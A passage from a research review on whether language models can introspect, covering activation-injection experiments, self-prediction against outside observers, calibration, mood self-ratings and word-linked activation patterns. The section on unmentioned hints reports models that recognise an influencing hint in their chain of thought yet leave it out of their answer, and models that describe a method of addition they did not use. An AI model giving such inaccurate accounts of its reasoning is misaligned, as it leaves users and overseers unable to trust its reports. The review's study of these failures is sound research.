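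Singh and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that the researchers they criticise define their targets functionally, and that a true self-monitor might represent a thought's content without any information about its source. Conversely, something as simple as their threshold rule could pass the test. Their results are therefore evidence against the claim that models detect *injections* in particular, but don't show whether models represent their own states.

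They would find a signal more convincing if it responded to many kinds of abnormal processing and the model also used it for something else, such as hedging its answers. Experimenters would also have to separate the signal from its usual cue, for example by producing large activations without an injection.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a more positive result for Gemma 3 27B, which can process pictures as well as text. The model was asked to report separately what it saw in an image and what thought, if any, had been injected. With 100 concepts not used to choose the settings, it detected 45% of injections. On 33% of trials it also named the concept as a thought and did not list it among the things it saw. It reported an injection on only 3 of 972 trials without one. The experiment used layer 37 of 62, whereas Gemma's best layer in Singh and colleagues' two-answer test was layer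 8. Telling a thought from a picture may be easier than telling it from an instruction to think about something, but the result shows that this model can distinguish injections from at least one kind of input.

### Disturbances that mean nothing

The meaning of a concept vector can influence the model's answer. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using two disturbances that carry no concept. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. At a dropout rate of one half, the list (4, 1, 7, 2) might become (8, 0, 0, 4). Gaussian noise changes each activation by a small random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero.

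Fornasiere and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation LawZero, showed eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters two copies of a sentence, labelled A and B. They disturbed each model's activations in every layer for one of the copies, then asked the model which copy had been disturbed. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model reached about 80% accuracy or more, compared with 50% for guessing, and most reached 100%.

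The disturbance might have led the model to pick the altered sentence whatever the question was. To check, the experimenters used one sentence about animals and one about cities, disturbed one of them, and asked which was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would be right only half the time. Each model had its own range of disturbance strengths in which it could locate the disturbance and still answer more than 95% of these questions correctly.

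A model might also pick the disturbed sentence because it assigns that text a lower probability. Fornasiere and colleagues tested this by measuring the probability each model assigned to the words of the second copy. Most models assigned those words a higher probability when the copy was disturbed, so they were not choosing the less likely text.

Fornasiere and colleagues also showed the models a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed. Without a disturbance, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most models said yes on at least 66% of dropout trials and 95.9% of noise trials. The disturbances did not cause a similar rise on unrelated questions. No model said yes to more than 17.1% of questions whose answer was no, such as whether an English sentence was in French. The researchers also asked whether a coin they had flipped had landed on heads.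 A general push toward saying yes should be easier to see on this question because it has no obvious answer. They concluded that the disturbance alone did not explain the rise in detections.

Three models did poorly on this yes-or-no test even though they located disturbances well: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B. Hahami and colleagues had found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training had made the Gemma and Olmo models more reluctant to say yes to any uncertain question.

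Two Qwen models could also identify, to some extent, which disturbance they had received. Qwen3 32B was strongly biased toward answering "dropout", but it showed no such bias when the choices were "masking" and "jitter". With those labels, it identified up to 86.7% of noise trials. Fornasiere and colleagues also tried 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", and none produced the same pattern. They cannot explain how the models connect the related labels with disturbances that, as far as the developers' reports show, the models never received in training.

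These results seem to conflict with the weak response to random vectors in Claude and in the Prague experiments. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise reports that models with 4 to 12 billion parameters scored below chance when asked to locate random vectors of the same length as its concept vectors. The strength of the added vectors probably explains part of the difference. Rubin and colleagues added vectors to OLMo 3 that were much longer than a typical activation, and the released base model's accuracy in layer 0 was too high for it to have missed most of the random vectors.

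### Generic damage and visible clues

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found no detection. He gave them questions from standard benchmarks, altered their activations, usually in layer 16, and asked whether their computation had changed. Besides sham trials, he used two controls:

- **Random changes** meant to disturb the model's next-word probabilities as much as the targeted change did. Matching only the length of the vectors is not enough, because a random vector usually does less damage than a meaningful one of the same length.
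- **A text-only observer**, an unaltered copy of the model that answered the same questions from the visible text. If an alteration garbles the output, any reader can infer that something went wrong, so a model's report must be better than the observer's to count as introspection.

Ferrara did not fully carry out either of these controls. The random changes matched the targeted ones in effect for only one model, and he used the weakest of three planned observers. These gaps matter less because no model passed, and none could even tell altered trials from sham trials.

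The main result comes from 11,216 pairs of trials on two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The AUROC was 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. From these data, Ferrara also found that any advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points. A smaller set of 508 pairs covering all eight models gave a d′ of zero. Some models barely varied their answers. On every usable trial in the smaller set, Qwen2.5 7B reported that nothing had changed, while Mistral 7B reported a change on 94.9% of altered trials and 89.5% of sham trials.

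Both models contained information about whether a trial had been altered. Probes on layer 16 identified altered trials with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and probes on later layers made no errors on 48 test examples. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to report changes in 400 random directions, then tested it on 100 new directions and 100 sham trials. It answered all 200 correctly, so his method could register accurate reports and the network could learn to produce them.

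The original Qwen2.5 7B reported lower confidence that nothing had changed on altered trials (0.620 on average) than on sham trials (0.858). Used as a detection score, this confidence gave an AUROC of 0.647. This was the best result among eight models, so chance may have inflated it. A general loss of certainty, as described in *Introspection or entropy?*, could also lower the model's confidence without any detection. Either way, information about the alteration reached the model's output through its stated confidence, but not through its yes-or-no answer.

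The random changes also complicate the null result, because GLM-4 9B's answers did respond to some internal alterations. The model reported a change on 38% of trials with a random change, compared with 4 of 88 sham trials (4.5%) and 6 of 90 targeted trials (6.7%). Ferrara interprets such results as a response to disturbance in general rather than to the particular thing he had altered. The random changes could also have made the model more likely to answer yes.

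### Why one model can pass and fail

Llama 3.1 8B took part in all four of the main studies above, which makes it possible to compare them without comparing different models.

| Study | Alteration | Question | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahami and colleagues | Concept vector in one early layer | Did you detect a thought? | No more movement towards "yes" than on factual questions |
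| Hahami and colleagues | Concept vector in one early layer | Which of ten sentences? | Up to 88% correct (guessing: 10%) |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | Dropout or noise in every layer | Which of two sentences? | About 80% correct or more at high strengths (guessing: 50%) |
| Singh and colleagues | Concept vector in layer 2 | Was a thought injected? | "Yes" on 35.8% of injections, 32.9% of obsession prompts and 19.6% of shams |
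| Ferrara | Change in layer 16 | Did anything change? | AUROC of 0.482 over 56 pairs (guessing: 0.5) |

**Question format** has the most direct evidence behind it. Hahami and colleagues used the same kind of injection to test whether a model could tell that an injection had occurred and which sentence it had affected. Only the question about location revealed any sensitivity. Comparing sentences cancels out any general shift in the model's answers, and the model does not have to decide how much oddness justifies a "yes". Ferrara also asked where the change had occurred, but he wanted a layer number, and the models declined to give one on 967 of 1,184 trials. Models often handle numbered sentences, but nothing in ordinary text would teach a model what its layer 16 is like.

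**The depth of the alteration** also affects the results, according to direct evidence. Localisation in Llama fell to chance when Hahami and colleagues moved the injection from the first few layers to layer 11 or beyond. OLMo's accuracy also dropped sharply between layers 0 and 6. Fornasiere and colleagues got slightly better results by disturbing only the first third of the layers than by disturbing all of them. Ferrara made no changes before layer 8, so even a question about sentences might have failed at the depth he mostly used.

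The strength of a change affects results within a study. When Fornasiere and colleagues increased it, the same models went from guessing to near-perfect localisation. Ferrara also varied the strength for two models, but their pooled answers stayed at chance. Because the studies measure strength in different ways, including dropout rates, vector lengths and effects on the next word, nobody can yet say whether Ferrara's changes were weaker than the ones that other models detected.

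**Breadth**, meaning how much of the network an alteration covers, has been only partly tested. Fornasiere and colleagues found that most models still reached 90% when the disturbed sentence was only three tokens long, but they did not restrict the noise to a single layer. Hahami and colleagues' 88% came from a single layer, so good localisation does not require a broad disturbance.

Model size cannot explain the contradiction, since Llama 3.1 8B produced results on both sides. Larger models may still be better at yes-or-no detection, but no study here separates the effect of size from the effects of training and design. In Fornasiere and colleagues' yes-or-no test, Qwen3 14B did better than the larger Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B.

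The null result and the near-perfect results can therefore both be correct. Ferrara's models did not report changes at particular sites in the middle of the network when he asked whether anything had changed. Llama, which Ferrara also tested, and other models could identify a strong or early disturbance when told that there was one. A direct test would apply Ferrara's alterations to one numbered sentence at a time, at several depths, and ask the model which sentence had changed.

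## Comparing a model's self-knowledge with an outside observer's

Researchers can also test for introspection without altering a model's activations. They ask the model to predict something about itself, give an outside observer the same task, and compare the scores. If an observer with the same evidence does equally well, the result doesn't show that the model used information the observer lacked. Song and colleagues' definition of privileged access requires this comparison, and Ferrara used a text-only observer for the same purpose.

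Suppose a model continues 100 number sequences and gives an even number for 70 of them. In separate conversations, the model predicts whether its answer to each sequence would be even or odd. A second model, trained on examples of the first model's answers, makes the same predictions. Always guessing "even" would be right 70% of the time.

| Model predicts itself | Other model predicts it | Always "even" | What the scores suggest |
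|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 60% | 70% | Neither model does better than ignoring the sequences |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | The model's answers are predictable, but not only by the model itself |
| 80% | 72% | 70% | The model may have information that the other model lacks |

Even the last result could occur without self-inspection, because the other model might be less capable in general or might have had too few examples to learn from.

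### Models that predict their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tried to rule out both explanations by giving the two models equal training and then swapping their roles. They asked models questions such as "If you received this prompt, what would be the second character of your answer?" Because the question is about a property of the answer, a model can't succeed by just answering the inner prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

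At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompts not in the training set. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Other models given the same amount of training on a model's behaviour predicted it less accurately than the model itself did.

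| Model whose answers are predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. More training data did not close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% when Binder and colleagues varied the number of examples. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

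The trained models also learned about the spread of their possible answers, although their training examples included only the most likely answer to each prompt. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its answer is then "a" 70% of the time. Llama's predictions came to reflect these proportions. On one set of animal prompts, training on its own behaviour reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while a model trained on another model's behaviour still had an error of 21.3.

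The models might still have been relying on remembered facts about themselves. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. This training also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model relying only on remembered facts would have predicted its old behaviour more often.

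The models could not beat the baseline at predicting features of long answers they would write, such as the sentiment of a film review, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply.

### Simulating an answer

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would explain both the successes and the failures. When asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract the "u" in later ones. If further training changed the continuation, the prediction would change too. But the model could not compute a whole film review in the layers available before it has to answer.

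Singh and colleagues accept that such a simulation would give the model privileged access, but not that it would involve second-order representation. The network would be answering a two-step question, as it does when it names the capital of the country where a river ends, and would not need to represent "Fuji" as its own likely answer. The simulation also creates the state that the model reports, whereas many philosophers think introspection must detect a state that already exists.

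The advantage also depends on what the observer is allowed to do. GPT-4o had to predict Llama's answers without running Llama. Anyone who could run Llama on the inner prompt could read off the second letter, probably with about the same amount of computation, so it is debatable whether this self-prediction counts as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition.

Models do not have an advantage in predicting themselves for every kind of behaviour. After training, Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answers, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict their behaviour on other evaluations. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions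 from the same records reached 0.28. The models also predicted themselves no better from their own record than from another model's.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much an explanation of one of a model's answers helps other models predict what that model will do next. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. But the same weights produce a model's explanations and its later answers, so an explanation could help with prediction by reflecting the model's general tendencies, without describing any internal state.

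### Near twins and judgements about grammar

What a model writes may predict its own behaviour best simply because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity by including nearly identical models, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They tested 21 public models, none of them specially trained to predict their own behaviour.

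For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct preference comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences themselves:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

To measure the model's stated preference, the researchers asked it questions such as which of two sentences was better English, and compared the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". If a model uses its own sentence probabilities to answer, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match those of a very similar model.

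The models showed no such advantage. They did well on grammar by both measures, but on 294 pairs where the models did not all agree, stated and direct preferences had an average correlation of no more than 0.25, even within a single model. A model's stated preferences matched the direct preferences of a nearly identical model about as well as they matched its own. The results were similar when models chose between two possible next words, including in nonsense sentences, which have no correct answer that would lead all models to agree.

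Comparing near twins is a very strict test, because if two models assign almost the same probabilities, even perfect introspection would give one of them little advantage in predicting itself. The weak correlation within each model is better evidence against introspection, since a model that read its own probabilities should show a strong one. Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before training, so both studies may show that models predict themselves poorly unless trained to do it.

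### Guessing the temperature

In their later work on privileged access, Song and colleagues repeated Comșa and Shanahan's temperature test with four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked each model to judge whether its temperature was high or low.

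Every model nearly always said the temperature was "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. Song and colleagues then showed the sentences and prompts to all four models. The models that wrote the sentences judged the temperature no more accurately than the others, and neither group did better than guessing.

The path analysis helps explain this failure. Temperature takes effect after the last layer, so the network never receives the setting. At best, it could re-estimate how unlikely its earlier words were. That would give it an advantage over a different model, but these results show no sign that the models used it.

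### Labels made from a model's own activations

A more direct test is to ask a model about its activations. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live measurement of their brain activity and learn to change it. They recorded a model's activations for sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour. They chose one direction in the space of activations and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 by where its activations fell along that direction. They put up to several hundred labelled sentences in the model's prompt and asked it to predict the label of a new one.

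Llama 3.1 8B improved as it saw more examples and did best when the direction came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. Ji-An and colleagues also used principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The model predicted labels based on the highest-ranked components better than labels based on lower-ranked ones. They concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

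But a model could also learn the labels from the sentences. If "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" has label 1 and the same sentence with "hated" has label 0, anyone can work out the pattern. Singh and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways:

- **Shuffled labels.** They randomly reassigned the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the model's activations, but its labels no longer matched the sentences' meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.
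- **Input-only classifiers.** For the highest-ranked component, they trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before any layer has processed them. Given as many examples as the models, these classifiers did as well or better.

The second result means that the models did not need access to later activations to do the task, though they may still have had it. Shuffling the labels might also have produced a direction along which activations vary little, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found that such directions are harder for models to report.

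Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026) raised a similar objection to a companion experiment, in which Ji-An and colleagues asked models to shift their activations towards a given label. A model could do this just by writing a more moral sentence. When Aoki and colleagues made four models repeat a fixed sentence and gave them only a score as feedback, the models showed at most small and inconsistent control over their activations.

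### Competing answers

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used labels that are harder to guess from a sentence's meaning. They gave models factual questions and a false answer to each, such as New York for the capital of France. They measured how strongly the true and false answers each appeared in the activations while a model reasoned, and labelled each strength low, middle or high. In a new conversation, the model saw 30 labelled examples and had to predict the labels for other questions. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

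Singh and colleagues trained input-only classifiers for this task too. The classifiers saw only the initial representations of two names in the prompt: the subject of the question (such as "France") and the false answer (such as "New York").

| Strength to predict | Llama 70B | Classifier for Llama | Gemma 3 27B | Classifier for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
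| False answer | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers had an advantage because they could learn from up to 450 examples instead of 30. Even so, two names contained much of the information needed for the labels. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on simple properties, such as how common a name is.

These classifiers do not fully explain two further results from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. They selected 356 questions on which Llama's and Gemma's activations differed, and had each model predict both its own labels and the other's. Both models did better on their own labels. This suggests that each model used something specific to itself, although that could be its knowledge of particular names rather than its current activations. Running the input-only classifiers on the same 356 questions would help separate these explanations.

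They also injected a representation of the false answer while keeping the text fixed. Gemma then rated the false answer's strength as high in 47% of cases, up from 17%. Injecting an unrelated answer had much less effect. The reports therefore depended on activations as well as text. But Singh and colleagues point out that if the model estimates the labels from the names, changing its representation of a name would also change the estimate. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues likewise acknowledge that ordinary processing of the injected content could produce the shift.

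### Confidence and calibration

The most useful thing a model could report about itself is probably whether its answer is likely to be right. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Researchers often measure this with expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

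A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. AUROC measures how well confidence distinguishes the two, as the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They also tested whether models predicted their own success better than they predicted another model's. Binder and colleagues describe the results of that comparison as mixed but generally positive for models of about GPT-3's ability.

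Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no such advantage in newer models. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. However, Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would do about as well as either model. These accuracies alone are weak evidence about whether Llama has private information.

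When the models could also see Llama's answers, Qwen did better than Llama at judging them. Qwen gets more of the exam questions right, so it can often tell that an answer is wrong because it knows the right one.

Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on records of eight models' right and wrong answers. It predicted the correctness of the much larger Llama 3 70B better than Llama's own confidence did, by 2.4 percentage points in accuracy and 0.265 in AUROC. It also had a lower calibration error than Qwen3 32B's own confidence (0.029 instead of 0.073), even though the records contained none of that model's answers. These results are a strong practical argument for using an outside predictor, but weaker evidence against introspection, because the predictor had learned from thousands of graded answers and the models' own confidence did not benefit from such training.

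### When the model and the observer agree

An outside observer can also match a model at predicting that model's success because both tend to get the same questions wrong. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If an observer model could predict perfectly which factual questions it would get right, it could use the same predictions for the other model and be correct about 80% of the time.

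Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, instead of asking the model for its confidence. The probes used either that model's activations or another's, recorded at the end of the question, before any answer. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage over the best outside source. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, they gave an advantage of about 5% for facts but none for mathematics. The factual advantage grew through the layers, as it might if the network were gradually retrieving a fact from memory.

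Selecting only questions on which the models disagree puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed points to the wrong prediction. But the mathematical questions were selected the same way and showed no gap, so this disadvantage probably does not explain the whole gap on factual questions. A model's activations therefore seem to contain some private information about whether it will get a fact right, although a probe cannot show that the model uses this information when stating its confidence.

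Comparing a model with an outside observer can miss introspection even when the model uses information about its own internal state. For example, a network might register whether it has retrieved a fact and base its confidence on that. It would be confident about the capital of France and unsure about the capital of a remote district. An observer who simply judged how well known each place was might give the same ratings. The two would then get the same score, and there would be no disagreements to examine, even though only the model had used internal information. To detect the difference, an experimenter would have to block the retrieval without changing the question and see whether the model's confidence fell. The observer's rating would stay the same, because the observer sees only the question.

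## Self-reports about ordinary, unaltered processing

Studies of unaltered processing come closest to everyday use, where a user asks a model how it reached an answer or how it finds the conversation, and nobody has planted a concept in the model or blocked one of its retrievals. But an experimenter who has planted the concept "bread" knows what a correct report would contain. Without such an intervention, researchers need another way to find out what the model was doing, and errors in that method can look like errors in the report.

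### Carrying the one

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It identifies two parallel routes, one that roughly estimates the sum and one that uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The model needs both routes to get the answer. For instance, if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

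When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had found that the model used a different one. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite the result as evidence that a model's account of an addition has little to do with how it reached the sum. They compare the model's account to the fictitious explanations people give of their own mental processes.

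The model presumably learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and learned to explain addition from people's explanations. Nothing in that training required its explanations to match its method. The activations from both addition routes were still in the cache while the model wrote its explanation, so they could have informed it, but the model had no reason to learn to use them that way.

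The example concerns one model and one kind of problem. It is also a report of a method, which Nisbett and Wilson found to be the least reliable type of report in people. The same model might be more accurate about an intermediate result than about how it computed that result.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can also establish what caused an answer without looking inside the model, by changing the prompt. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question but switches to C when the experimenter adds a line saying that the user thinks the answer is C. The hint caused the switch, so an honest account of the answer should mention it. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and researchers check whether the hint appears there as a reason.

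*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights, most of them newer. The models answered 498 questions from two sets of exam and science questions, with six kinds of hint ranging from a user's opinion to an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

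Models acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of those cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, at only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

Small differences between these figures mean little, because the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young applied three grading methods to the same 10,276 cases. The gap between the best and worst models is far larger.

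A high rate of acknowledging hints does not show that a model can identify what influenced its answer. The hint is in the prompt, so a model that mentioned every hint it read would score 100% without any information about which ones had changed its answer. The published rates lack a comparison with trials in which the model read a hint and kept its original answer. If the model named the hint as a reason just as often on those trials, its acknowledgements would not indicate whether the hint had influenced it.

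A model's failure to mention a hint doesn't show that the information was missing, either. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. A keyword search can't distinguish "the metadata says C" from "I chose C because of the metadata", so 87.5% may overstate how often models recognise the influence. But the models had written about many of the hints that they then left out of their answers.

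Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A general inability to detect hints would not produce such a difference. It more likely reflects what the model has learned to mention. These studies therefore give good grounds for distrusting a model's account of its reasons, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it could have given a better one.

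### Rating a mood from 0 to 9

Companies and researchers sometimes ask models to rate their own states with a number, for example when assessing model welfare. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with activations in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The first version of their paper was more favourable to numeric self-reports, but in the revised version they warn against relying on them.

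They studied four mood-like states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To build a probe for wellbeing, they had each model answer neutral questions under an instruction to be happy and again under an instruction to be sad, and took the direction in which the average activations differed. They then checked the probes without using any ratings. When they steered a model towards "happy", another model comparing the replies usually identified the happier one. Across all models and states, this judge was right 63% to 97% of the time.

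Each model then held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. After every reply, the experimenters asked how happy the model was "right now, from 0 to 9", or the equivalent for another state. They removed the question and answer before the conversation continued, so that neither could affect later turns. They calculated the rating by averaging the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. For example, a model that gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40% would have a rating of 7.4.

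Over the ten turns, the average ratings for all four states rose, while the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell. The two measures were also only weakly related within a turn, unless the experimenters read the probe after asking the question. In the table, a value of 0.1 means that a probe score one standard deviation higher goes with a rating 0.1 standard deviations higher.

| Where the experimenters read the probe | Link with the rating, averaged over models |
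|---|---|
| During the reply before the question | 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the state |
| After the user's next ordinary message | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| After the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |

The question about mood shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the user's next ordinary message. So the rating mostly followed a state that the question had helped to create, but a user who asks for a rating wants to know about the state before the question. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the scores just as much, so the cause may be the sudden demand for a single digit, which all the questions shared, rather than the subject of mood.

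The ratings depended on the model's activations. Steering along a probe moved the matching rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. Martorell and Bianchi note that this meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection. But a rating was linked more closely to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when picking a probe at random would give 8. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating had a link of 0.77 with the interest probe but only 0.10 with its own probe, wellbeing. A more sensitive test did find that ratings were somewhat more closely linked to the right probe, though. A model's rating of itself was tied to its rating of the user almost as closely as to its rating of "the assistant". Larger models were no better at reporting the specific state they had been asked about.

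How much this counts against the ratings depends on how accurate the probes are. If a probe and a rating each have a correlation of 0.5 with the true state, and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other will be only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though both carry real information. The checks on the probes make it unlikely that the probes were useless, but the checks mostly used strong contrasts between happy and sad replies, which are easier to detect than the small changes in an ordinary conversation.

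A close match could also mislead because, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge, their probes may measure the mood expressed in the text. If so, a model could match its probe by judging the tone of the conversation, as any reader can. They also point out that a probe read after the question may partly pick up the digit the model is about to print, so even the link of 0.33 may be overstated. They used one wording for each question and did not let the models reason first, so other ways of asking might work better.

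### Patterns linked to words

Martorell and Bianchi chose four states and asked about each. Anthropic's workspace study, published in July 2026, instead looked for whatever a model could put into words. Its name comes from global workspace theory, according to which the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many separate processes at once, including speech.

The study's method begins with a small change to the residual stream at one layer and token position, and measures how it changes the last layer's result there and at every later position. Suppose that raising one activation by 0.01 raises the final score for "bread" by 0.03 in one prompt, 0.01 in a second and 0.02 in a third. The average effect is 2 units of score per unit of activation. A table of such effects for all the activations is called a Jacobian. With x(t, l) again standing for the residual stream at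 position t after layer l, the method computes

J(l) = average of ∂x(t′, last) / ∂x(t, l)

over 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions in which t′ is the same as t or later. Researchers multiply a layer's activations by J(l) and apply the network's usual output step. The result is a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say, now or later. The logit lens leaves out J(l), as if every layer wrote in the same format as the last.

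Almost any pattern might lead to the word "bread" in some conversation about a bakery, so the Jacobian lens uses averaging to keep the patterns that lead to it across many contexts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the term "J-space" for the part of the activations built from a few such patterns. About 25 word patterns are active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

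The lens can show a report forming before anyone has altered the model's processing. When the researchers began Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought, the model was most likely to supply the word "elephant". The lens already showed "elephant" while the model was reading the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald could not explain why Llama kept guessing "apple". That word may also have arisen while the model was reading the prompt, but nobody has tested this.

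As the study recognises, patterns chosen for their effect on words can be expected to affect reports. Its better evidence is the comparison described earlier, in which swapping the small word-linked part of a concept's pattern moved the new item into Claude's top few likely answers far more often than swapping the much larger remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder again but held the relevant word patterns at their original values, the effect fell to zero, so even the remainder's small influence on the report had passed through the word-linked part.

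Claude could also control these patterns to some extent. The lens showed a concept in a substantial fraction of trials when the prompt told Claude to think about it, less often when the prompt told Claude to ignore it, and almost never when the prompt gave no instruction about it. Anthropic says that Claude has trouble changing patterns outside the J-space this way. But in some tests, merely mentioning a concept increased its presence almost as much as telling Claude to concentrate on it, so part of what looks like control may be ordinary priming. In Lindsey's aquarium experiment, by contrast, mentions had little or no effect.

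What a model can report also depends on what it is asked. In one test, Claude read the same passage after being asked either for the next word or for that word's part of speech. When it was asked for the next word, it correctly gave an adjective, but the lens never showed "adjective". When it was asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. As in the mood study, asking about a state changed it, but here the change made accurate information available for the answer.

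### One fact, stored twice

The most informative experiments tested one fact across several tasks. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the lens pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read the question. Claude said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. If the passage contained a French sentence, Claude still detected the change of language, even though the swap should have made the surrounding text seem French too. Results were similar across eight passages.

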